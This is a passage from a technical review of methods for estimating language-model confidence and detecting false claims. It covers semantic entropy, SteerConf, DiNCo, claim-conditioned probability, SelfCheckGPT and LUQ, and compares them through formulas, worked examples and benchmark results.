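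The weights u and d reduce the influence of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the main answer. A separate language-inference model estimates whether one claim implies or contradicts another. The uniqueness weight u is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each claim in the list, including the alternative itself, implies the alternative. Two versions of the same alternative therefore count half each. The weight d is the probability that the alternative and the main answer contradict each other, averaged over both directions. Without these weights, the AUROC of normalised confidence for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.853 to 0.778, below the 0.817 of unmodified P(True).

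The separate requests also matter because a model that sees all the candidates together can adjust its numbers to add up to 1, which hides the contradictions. In a trial with ten candidates per question, the total confidence was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly, although it was close to 0 for many of them. The total therefore helps predict errors, but only if the numbers don't have to sum to 1.

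The full DiNCo score averages the normalised confidence and the share of sampled answers that match the main one. The main tests used five alternatives and five samples. With log-probabilities, DiNCo improved on P(True) for every model tested. For Qwen3-8B on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.879 and calibration error fell from 0.240 to 0.097. Almost no two questions had the same score.

The gains were much less certain without log-probabilities. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. In the text-only version, the model lists its own alternatives and gives a percentage for each.

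| Method | Log-probabilities | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses with stated probabilities | No | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | No | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DiNCo, text only | No | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| P(True) | Yes | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| DiNCo | Yes | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
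| Likelihood of the answer | Yes | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |

Text-only DiNCo produced more realistic confidence scores than agreement among samples, but it ranked answers worse on both models. For GPT-4.1, its AUROC was even lower than that of the ten stated guesses. One likely reason is that the percentages for the alternatives are coarse and unreliable, so dividing by them adds noise. A developer who can see only text and mainly wants to catch errors on questions like these would do better to compare samples.

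Wang and Zhang obtained a better result on easier questions with a simplified version in which the model lists five candidates in one reply. Its average AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.722 for a single stated number. Some of that gain comes from the sampled answers, which make up half of the score.

### Varying the demand for caution

SteerConf, the method Zhou and colleagues' paper is named after, tests whether a model's confidence stays the same when the prompt pushes it up or down. It asks the question five times, using versions of the prompt that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which also tests SteerConf, reproduces the wording. The cautious version tells the model to avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and the very cautious version adds that it should "tend to give low confidence on almost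 all of the answers". The two confident versions encourage higher confidence, and the middle version doesn't push the model either way.

The program combines the five replies into one score:

score = m × a × 1 / (1 + s/m)

where m is the mean stated confidence, s is its standard deviation, and a is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose a model states 95% for two questions under the middle prompt. For the first question, the five values are 85%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and all the answers agree. The score is 0.88. For the second, the values are 40%, 70%, 95%, 95% and 100%, and one answer differs. The score is 0.50. The plain request would have tied the two questions, and SteerConf separates them.

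Asking the model to be cautious can help even without the formula. On an object-counting task, only half of the answers to which GPT-3.5 assigned 100% confidence were right. With the very cautious prompt, about 90% of the answers assigned 100% confidence were right, as were about 10% of those assigned 10%.

Zhou and colleagues compared the full method with others on five benchmarks of maths, law, dates, general knowledge and business ethics. The models reasoned in writing each time. Two of the rival methods come from Xiong and colleagues' study: one repeats the same request, and the other adds misleading information to see whether the model keeps its answer. These are the average AUROC values:

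| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Five guesses in one reply | 0.652 | 0.541 |
| Same request five times | 0.730 | 0.652 |
| Five requests with misleading information | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| SteerConf | 0.754 | 0.745 |

SteerConf did best on both models, but much of its advantage over a single request comes from asking five times. On GPT-3.5, repeating the same request produced most of the gain, and varying the caution added only 0.024. On Llama 3, varying the caution added 0.093, about half of the total gain. The calibration results are harder to trust because the paper reports two different calibration errors for Llama 3 with SteerConf on the law questions, 0.209 in one table and 0.033 in another.

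The method sometimes did harm. When GPT-4 answered the business ethics questions without written reasoning, SteerConf lowered its AUROC from 0.841 to 0.776.

In Wang and Zhang's test, SteerConf had a high average AUROC of 0.826, but its scores for a newer model, GPT-5-mini, were far too low on the CoQA questions. The model answered 96% of them correctly under this method, yet the calibration error was 0.440. Wang and Zhang think the model responded too strongly to the most cautious prompt. A model that follows instructions closely will state low confidence when told to, even for well-supported answers, which lowers the mean of its stated confidence and raises the standard deviation. The scores still had an AUROC of 0.776 on those questions, so they remained useful for ranking answers, but a cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected most of the correct ones.

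## Comparing several sampled answers

Much of SteerConf's advantage came from asking the same question several times. A developer can leave out the stated confidence and check only whether the answers agree. This can expose confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

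In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this disagreement. One version uses log-probabilities and another needs only text.

### Semantic entropy step by step

The calculation has five steps:

1. The program sends the same question several times, often ten, at a temperature that lets the answers vary.
2. A language-inference model takes pairs of answers and judges whether each one entails (logically implies) the other.
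3. The program puts answers that entail each other into one group, which represents one meaning.
4. It gives each group a probability, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. It computes the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ P(group) log P(group).

The inference model receives the question along with the answers because short answers depend on it for their meaning. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse, so they go into different groups.

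Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program rarely has to test them all. It compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The method uses log-probabilities only in the fourth step. The full version adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups. Farquhar and colleagues first normalise each answer's log-probability by length. The discrete version uses each group's share of the answers instead. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time.

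For example, suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The discrete version gives

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers had the same meaning, the result would be 0. Ten different meanings would give 2.30.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings. Suppose a program draws each answer once. If it has the probabilities, it gets the correct value of 0.33 for the entropy over meanings. Without them, it can only count two answers for Paris and one for London, which gives 0.64. It would need many more samples to estimate how rare "London" is.

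The 2023 and 2024 papers use different formulas for the full version. In the 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues average −log P over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For group probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their formula gives 1.34, while the 2024 formula gives 0.90. A developer who copies a threshold therefore needs to know which formula it was set for.

### How much agreement proves

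Ten identical answers give a discrete semantic entropy of zero, but the model might still sometimes answer differently. If the chance of some other answer is q, ten samples all agree with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 0.05 when q = 0.26. Ten identical answers are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 26% chance of some other answer. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of samples.

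| Identical answers | Chance of another answer could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |

Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average, because they tend to miss rare meanings. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90 nats, but the discrete version averages 0.78 with ten samples and 0.53 with three. This estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, which is 1.10 for three. The bias affects rankings less than values, since every question normally gets the same number of samples. But a threshold set with ten samples would accept too many answers if the developer later cut the number to three.

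Ties are another problem with the discrete version because it has few possible scores. Three answers can all agree, split two to one, or all differ, which gives three possible scores. Five answers give seven possible scores. As with bunched confidence values, a threshold can't separate questions with the same score.

### Tests of semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested the full version on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer, while TriviaQA requires the model to know it. These are the AUROC values for the largest model, with ten samples per question:

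| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Entropy over wordings, length-normalised | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Number of groups | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Grouping answers by meaning improved on entropy over wordings by only 0.01 to 0.03. Counting the groups is the simplest text-only score, and it did worst because it ignores their sizes. A split of nine to one and a split of five to five both count as two groups, although the first suggests a much more settled answer. Discrete semantic entropy distinguishes these two splits.

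Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger benefit from grouping. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary maths. Each set had 400 test questions. The program sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1, and the researchers marked the latter as right or wrong. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC values were:

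| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The difference between the two studies probably comes from answer length. TriviaQA answers in the first study were mostly a word or a short phrase, which can be worded in only a few ways. In the second study, the models answered in full sentences averaging about 96 characters, so the entropy over wordings was high even when the sampled answers had the same meaning.

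Farquhar and colleagues report that the discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full version and beat the other methods. With ten samples, a user who can see only text therefore seems to lose little by counting answers, compared with using the full version. But a user with log-probabilities could also use the likelihood of a single greedy answer, which ranked answers slightly better than any of the ten-sample entropy measures in tests by Aichberger and colleagues.

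### Answers in the wrong group

Both versions depend on the inference model to group answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand on each dataset and found about 93% correct for TriviaQA and 95% for CoQA. Putting ten answers that share a meaning into one group takes nine correct comparisons. At 93% accuracy, with independent errors, the program would succeed only about half the time. The real failure rate should be lower because many sampled answers are nearly identical and easy to match, but occasional false alarms are unavoidable.

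Sometimes the grouping follows the rule correctly and still gives a poor result. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The program put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the model's answers were consistent. If six of ten answers gave the full date and four gave only the year, the discrete entropy would be 0.67 nats, compared with 0 if all ten were in one group.

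Grouping can also put together answers that differ in meaning. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, show ten answers to a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. They include "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and the unfinished "because they were". Few of the ten answers contradict one another, so a measure based on contradiction indicates low uncertainty. But the answers don't support one another either, so a measure based on entailment indicates high uncertainty. In their experiments, entailment was generally the better basis for comparing answers.

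Even a good inference model can't make the groups fully consistent, because it may match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C. The program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, so the grouping then depends on which answer comes first.

### Measuring similarity without groups

Lin and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing decision by using the inference model's probabilities directly. For each pair of answers, they average the probability of entailment over the two directions to get a similarity w between 0 and 1. They treat the answers as points in a network, with w as the strength of the link between two points, and derive several scores from this network. None of the scores requires log-probabilities from the model being judged.

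The simplest uses an answer's degree, which is the sum of its similarities to all the answers, including itself:

confidence in answer i = (1/m) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

uncertainty of the question = 1 − (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where m is the number of answers. Suppose a model is asked which city had Zeus as its patron god and answers "Olympia", "Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". The first two answers have a similarity of 0.9, "Olympia" and "Corinth" have 0.1, and "Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth" have 0.2. With each answer's similarity to itself set at 1, the degrees are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.3. The uncertainty is 1 − 5.4/9, or 0.40, and the three answers have confidences of 0.67, 0.70 and 0.43.

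Semantic entropy gives each question one score, whereas this method also scores each answer, which helps when the program has to choose which answer to show. Lin and colleagues found that picking the answer with the highest confidence usually improved accuracy, even when the system answered every question.

A second score estimates the number of meanings without forcing it to be a whole number. It uses the eigenvalues λ of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian, which describes how the network is connected:

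number of meanings ≈ Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the groups are clearly separated, this score equals the number of groups. For the three answers about Zeus it is 1.75, slightly less than two because "Corinth" is weakly linked to the others. A third score, eccentricity, uses the same matrix to place the answers in a space where similar ones lie close together, then measures how far each answer is from the centre.

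The researchers tested these scores on OPT, two generations of Llama and GPT-3.5, using CoQA, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, drawn from Google searches. Replacing hard groups usually made much more difference than the choice among the three scores. For GPT-3.5 on CoQA with 20 samples, counting groups had an AUROC of 0.524, hardly better than guessing, while the degree-based uncertainty had 0.715 on the same answers.

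Scoring each answer separately helped most when the answers varied widely. For the first Llama model on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.871 with one score per question to 0.946 with one per answer. For Llama 2, which the researchers sampled at a lower temperature, it rose only from 0.891 to 0.894.

### Few samples and many

Lin and colleagues also compared their scores with semantic entropy that uses log-probabilities, at four sample sizes. The table averages the results over nine combinations of model and dataset, excluding GPT-3.5 because it returned no log-probabilities. Each figure is the accuracy, in percent, of the answers that remain after some questions are withheld, averaged over every possible share withheld. With 20 samples, withholding questions at random gives 48.3, and using a perfect score to choose which to withhold gives 72.2.

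| Samples | Degree (text only) | Semantic entropy (with log-probabilities) | Combinations where semantic entropy did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 7 of 9 |
| 5 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 5 of 9 |
| 10 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 3 of 9 |
| 20 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 1 of 9 |

Log-probabilities helped most when there were few samples, as the Paris and London example would suggest. A probability shows that an answer is rare even if it has appeared only once. With more samples, the text alone shows how common each answer is. When the number of samples rose from 3 to 20, the text-only score gained 4.9 points and semantic entropy gained 1.5.

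The table doesn't isolate the value of log-probabilities, because the two methods also compare answers differently. Semantic entropy used hard groups, which the researchers formed with a looser rule than Kuhn and colleagues had used. They merged two answers whenever entailment was more probable than contradiction in both directions, even if the inference model rated the answers as most likely unrelated. Some of semantic entropy's deficit at 20 samples may come from this rule. A method that combined log-probabilities with graded similarity might do better than either method in the table.

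Even three samples were much better than none, with a text-only score of 61.6, more than halfway from random withholding to a perfect score. For a developer without log-probabilities, going from three samples to ten adds 4 points, and going from ten to 20 adds less than 1. Kuhn and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement beyond ten samples on CoQA. Since every sample is another call to the model, five to ten is a reasonable starting point.

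Several recent methods try to get more out of the same samples. Wang and Zhang describe Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, from 2025, which also replaces groups with graded similarities:

uncertainty = −(1/m) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

where s is the similarity between two answers and τ controls how strongly close matches count. An answer with many close neighbours lowers the total. With τ = 1, the Zeus answers score −1.77, which is between −2.10 for three identical answers and −1.55 for three unrelated ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so the minus signs do no harm. SINdex, also from 2025, keeps the groups but adjusts each group's share according to how similar its members are. Kernel Language Entropy, from 2024, counts an "unrelated" verdict from the inference model as half as supportive as entailment.

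These refinements can break ties between questions whose sampled answers form groups of the same sizes. But no formula can account for a meaning missing from the samples, so three agreeing answers remain weak evidence even with a finer comparison.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) describes a method that deliberately generates answers with different meanings. The method outperformed earlier ones on several sets of free-form questions. Simply counting these answers would be misleading, because the search makes rare meanings look common. Correcting for this requires the probability of each answer, so the method is less useful to people who see only text.

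When only the text of the answers is available, adding a different kind of signal may be more useful than finding a better formula for comparing the samples. For example, the model's stated confidence can distinguish between two questions even when all the samples agree on each. Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods and found that none was best under all conditions, but those combining several signals did well under most.

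### The effect of temperature

Comparing samples only works if they can differ. At a temperature of 0, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so every score based on comparing samples becomes useless. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy without changing what the model has learned. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats.

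Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and at 1.5 many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. At that temperature, the inference model judged only 61% of the pairs correctly. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find their results particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. They also excluded the least likely tokens, which may have prevented some nonsensical answers.

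Log-probabilities are more useful at low temperatures. Lin and colleagues repeated their comparison at a temperature of 0.5 and found that semantic entropy generally did better than the text-only scores when there were few samples, though the text-only scores improved from about ten samples on. With three samples from the first Llama model on TriviaQA, the text-only score beat semantic entropy by 79.9 to 77.5 at a temperature of 1 but trailed it by 87.3 to 92.2 at 0.5.

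Developers can't choose the temperature on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which also return no log-probabilities. They can still sample several answers, because different reasoning paths may lead to different answers. But they can't raise the temperature if the answers vary too little, or set it to 0 to request the model's most likely answer. An answer from the largest group, or the one with the highest degree, is a reasonable substitute for the most likely answer.

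Before relying on agreement between sampled answers, a developer can ask the model questions whose answers it is unlikely to know, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and tell it to guess. If ten replies to such a question are all the same, agreement on other questions is little evidence that the model knows the answer. The developer should also repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, since a change in a hidden setting would shift every score.

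### Errors that every sample repeats

More samples don't help when the model repeats the same error every time, as in the Great Wall example. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss errors learned from the training text.

The results from Kuhn and colleagues give a rough idea of how common this is. When OPT answered a CoQA question wrongly, its ten samples fell into 1.77 groups on average. Every question has at least one group, so at most 77% of these questions can have had two or more, and for at least 23% all ten samples were in the same group. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the researchers marked answers by word overlap with a reference, which matched human judgement on only 89% of the 200 CoQA answers they checked.

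Errors that a model repeats across samples limit how well any agreement score can work. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, with full agreement among its samples on each of those. Of the 300 wrong answers, 90 also have full agreement. A system that accepts only unanimous answers would accept 790, of which 89% are right, and unanimity is already the strictest threshold. The AUROC in this example can't exceed 0.85, because 30% of the pairs of right and wrong answers are tied. The AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues report already reflects repeated errors, because they counted every wrong answer as an error, not only confabulations.

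Rewording the question may expose some of these errors. Wang and Zhang describe a method called SPUQ, from 2024, which changes the question's wording, the system message or the temperature and checks whether the original answer survives:

confidence = Σᵢ (answer similarityᵢ × question similarityᵢ) / Σᵢ question similarityᵢ

The method weights each new answer by how closely its question resembles the original, because rewording can accidentally change the question's meaning. Suppose three rewordings have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 to the original question. The first two produce the same answer as the original, and the third produces an answer with a similarity of 0.2 to it. The weighted average gives a confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.73 if all three answers counted equally.

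Inverse-Entropy, from 2025, also uses reworded questions. It measures the similarities among the questions and among their answers, and estimates how uncertain the question would be given only the answer. This uncertainty is higher when the two sets of similarities correspond poorly.

Rewording the prompt should be most useful for catching errors that depend on the prompt. Repeating the child's prompt from the experiment by Simhi and colleagues would not have revealed the error about hydrochloric acid, but a plainer wording might have. A misconception learned from training text is likely to survive most rewordings. To catch it, a developer needs information from outside the model, such as a reference document or a second model that doesn't share the mistake.

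## Finding false claims inside a long answer

Short answers to the same question either agree or differ, but a long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one. Take this invented biography:

"Elena Marsh was a Scottish botanist. She was born in Perth in 1921 and studied at the University of Glasgow. She published her study of alpine mosses in 1958."

Suppose the study appeared in 1963 and the rest of the passage is true. The passage makes six claims, about Marsh's nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year and university, and the date of her study. With one score for the whole passage, a program can only accept or withhold all six, and an editor doesn't know which to check first.

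Whole-answer scores become less useful as answers get longer, because most long answers contain some error. If a model gets 10% of its claims wrong, independently, 88% of its 20-claim answers include at least one false claim. Graded scores can also penalize a short answer whose claims are all supported. LongWiki, the long-form benchmark that Agnimo and colleagues used, combines the share of claims supported by Wikipedia with the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48. The researchers treated scores below 0.5 as errors when they computed AUROC, so this answer would count as an error.

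Log-probabilities have an advantage here because each belongs to a position in the text. A program can trace a low probability at "1958" to the claim about the study. Sampled passages don't line up like this. A second biography of Marsh might begin with her teaching career and never mention mosses, so the program first has to match the parts of the two texts that cover the same topic.

### Claim-Conditioned Probability

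A low probability at some position is still ambiguous. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) distinguish three reasons why probability spreads over several words. The model may be choosing between different kinds of claim (such as where Marsh published or when), different wordings of the same claim, or competing facts (such as different years). Only competing facts suggest an error, so their method, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), is meant to remove the effect of the other two.

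1. A language model splits the answer into claims, and the program matches each claim to its words in the text.
2. At each word, the program takes the ten likeliest candidates, including the word the model wrote, and substitutes each one into the text.
3. A language-inference model compares each altered text with the original. If the altered text entails the original, the candidate has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the candidate is a competing fact. If it does neither, the program treats it as a different kind of claim and ignores it.
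4. The program computes a value for each word and multiplies the values within each claim:

CCP(word) = Σ P(same meaning) / (Σ P(same meaning) + Σ P(contradicting))

claim uncertainty = 1 − CCP(word₁) × CCP(word₂) × …

Function words such as "the" always get a value of 1. The table applies the formula, with invented probabilities, to two words in the last sentence about Marsh.

| Word written | Same meaning | Contradicting | Ignored | CCP |
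|---|---|---|---|---|
| "study" (0.50) | "survey" (0.30) | None | "first" (0.20) | 0.80 / 0.80 = 1 |
| "1958" (0.40) | None | "1963" (0.30), "1961" (0.10) | "Edinburgh" (0.15), "Latin" (0.05) | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |

The plain probabilities of the two words are similar, so a threshold that flagged the date would probably also flag the harmless "study". CCP separates them clearly. If every other word in the claim has a value of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.50.

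Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. They labelled the claims with FactScore, a tool that checks each claim against Wikipedia. These are the AUROC values for English, where "likelihood" multiplies the probabilities of the claim's words:

| Model | CCP | Likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
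| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

CCP scored highest on every model, but none of these values is high. Mistakes by FactScore probably account for part of this, since it agreed with human annotators on only 77% of a sample of 100 claims by Vicuna. Against the human labels on that sample, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, FactScore 0.72 and likelihood 0.67. With so few claims, CCP's lead over FactScore, which has access to Wikipedia, could easily be chance. Its lead over likelihood is more convincing because it matches the results on the larger sets.

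All the scores did better on the first few sentences of a biography than on the whole text. The researchers suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. If so, the scores are least reliable for obscure facts, which are the ones readers most need help judging.

OpenAI's API returned only five alternatives per token at the time, and Fadeeva and colleagues think this may have hurt CCP on GPT-3.5. In a separate test, cutting the list from ten to five lowered AUROC by 0.02, and lists longer than eight didn't improve it further. So the short list probably explains only part of CCP's low result on GPT-3.5.

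Later work supports CCP's accuracy but not its speed. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared CCP with other probability-based methods on 16 open-weight models and 9,359 claims in English, French, German and Spanish. CCP had the best overall AUROC. The paper's own method, KTC, came a close second without using a language-inference model. It looks up which words most often appear beside each candidate token in Wikipedia. "699" and "499" have similar neighbours because one can replace the other in a price, so KTC treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so it treats them as compatible. When all the candidates contradict one another, KTC's score equals their ordinary token entropy, and the score falls towards zero as they become more compatible.

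KTC did better than CCP among the most suspicious claims. When the methods flagged enough claims to find as many as a fifth of the false ones, an average of 78% of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69% for CCP. This matters to an editor who has time to check only a few claims. But the researchers chose KTC's best settings on the same data, so the 78% may be slightly too high.

KTC increased generation time by 5.6%, while a CCP setup of comparable accuracy increased it by 46%, even with a graphics processor. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an increase of only 3% to 8% for CCP. The two groups used different models and hardware, so their results may not hold for other systems.

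### The entropy-production detector

A developer with labelled answers can skip the claim splitting and the language-inference model by using the detector from Moslonka and colleagues. This is the one that weights each rank's contribution to token entropy, which for the k-th likeliest token is

sₖ = −pₖ log₂ pₖ

For each rank, the program takes the average contribution over the answer and the largest one:

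score = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ × average(sₖ) + Σₖ γₖ × maximum(sₖ)

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the weights β and γ from answers marked right or wrong. With 15 alternatives per token, there are only 31 weights, so a few hundred to a few thousand labelled answers should be enough. Including the maximum keeps one uncertain date from being averaged out.

The main test used trivia questions. The table shows AUROC for the detector, for average entropy (which needs no training), and for HalluDetect, an earlier trained detector.

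| Model | Average entropy | HalluDetect | Entropy-production detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.787 | 0.820 |
| Falcon3 10B | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.858 |

The trained detector's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of average entropy. Its lead over HalluDetect was smaller and disappeared on Ministral. When the researchers applied the weights learned from trivia to a second question set, WebQuestions, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.73, though it still beat the other methods. Developers should therefore collect labels from their own task.

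The same weights also worked well for detecting whether a model had been given the pages it needed to answer a question. The researchers wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had the models answer with and without the relevant pages. The detector distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. It is therefore a promising way to detect when a search step has failed to find the right document, but the test covered only one report and did not measure whether individual statements were false.

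Performance on Falcon3 levelled off at about eight to ten alternatives per token, fewer than the 20 that some APIs return.

There is much less evidence that the detector can find errors inside a text. It calculates a running risk score for each token using weights that Moslonka and colleagues trained on short answers with one label each. To test the highlighting, they asked researchers from their laboratory whether it looked acceptable, and the majority approved 78% of 334 examples. This test doesn't measure how many false claims the highlighting catches. The detector also reacts to uncertainty about wording, especially at the start of an answer, so in the biography of Marsh it could well highlight "study" along with "1958".

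### SelfCheckGPT

Users who see only text can look for the same error by generating more biographies. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The method takes one answer to check, samples up to 20 more at temperature 1, and compares each sentence of the original with every sample.

The paper tests five ways to make the comparison. The most accurate uses a language model to judge whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average over all the samples is the sentence's inconsistency score. Another method, which needs less computation, uses a language-inference model to estimate the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. A third counts words across all the passages and scores the sentence by its rarest word. The fourth uses questions generated from the text, and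 the fifth uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity between sentences.

Manakul and colleagues tested these versions on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators marked all 1,908 sentences and found something wrong in 73% of them. GPT-3's API returned log-probabilities, so the researchers could compare both approaches on the same sentences.

The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are of the kind being sought, and recall is the share of all such sentences that the method flags. Random guessing gets a score equal to the proportion of such sentences in the data. The middle column shows results for the harder task of finding entirely wrong sentences in passages that aren't entirely made up.

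| Score | Any error | Entirely wrong | Accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Average log-probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language inference | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking a model | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

Using twenty extra samples worked clearly better than using simple scores from GPT-3's own probabilities. But those scores give filler words the same weight as facts, a problem CCP was later designed to fix. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't include SelfCheckGPT in their comparison, and Dentan and colleagues compared only probability-based methods, so neither study shows whether sampling would also beat CCP. GPT-3 also made far more errors than the models in Fadeeva and colleagues' test, where between 6% and 29% of claims were false.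 The results are best read as an early demonstration that text alone can be a strong indicator of which claims are false.

Four samples may work nearly as well as 20. When the researchers averaged the sentence scores and compared them with human ratings of whole passages, the correlation was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. Checking every sentence against every sample still takes many model calls, about 160 for a passage of eight sentences with 20 samples.

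Moslonka and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT with their detector on trivia questions. SelfCheckGPT, using ten samples, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.81, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the detector. But they used the BERTScore version, which in the original test was the weakest of the five versions at finding sentences with any error. The answers were also short, so the comparison did little to test SelfCheckGPT's strength on longer text.

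### LUQ and agreement across whole passages

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, found that the agreement scores designed for short answers often failed on responses of 100 words or more. Two biographies of the same person look similar as wholes even if their details conflict. LUQ therefore makes the comparison sentence by sentence, as SelfCheckGPT does, but in every direction. It treats each response in turn as the one to check:

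support for response i = average P(entailed) over its sentences and all other responses

uncertainty = 1 − average support over all responses

P(entailed) compares only entailment and contradiction, leaving out the "neutral" verdict. LUQ-Atomic, a variant of LUQ, first splits the responses into single facts. Another variant, LUQ-Pair, compares individual sentences with each other and keeps the best match. Both did better than the original LUQ.

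Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the scores correlated with the share of true claims in a biography, again using FactScore. A correlation of −1 would mean that uncertainty rose in exact proportion as accuracy fell. The last two methods in this table require log-probabilities.

| Model | LUQ | SelfCheckGPT, language inference | Semantic entropy | Likelihood of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
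| Yi-34B | −0.74 | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.21 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.51 | −0.17 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.72 | −0.67 | −0.59 | −0.29 |

Comparing sentences across samples mattered more than having log-probabilities for ranking whole passages. LUQ was only slightly better than SelfCheckGPT. LUQ's correlation was weaker for GPT-4, at −0.60, partly because GPT-4 declined to answer many questions about obscure people. The biographies it did write were mostly accurate, which left less variation to detect.

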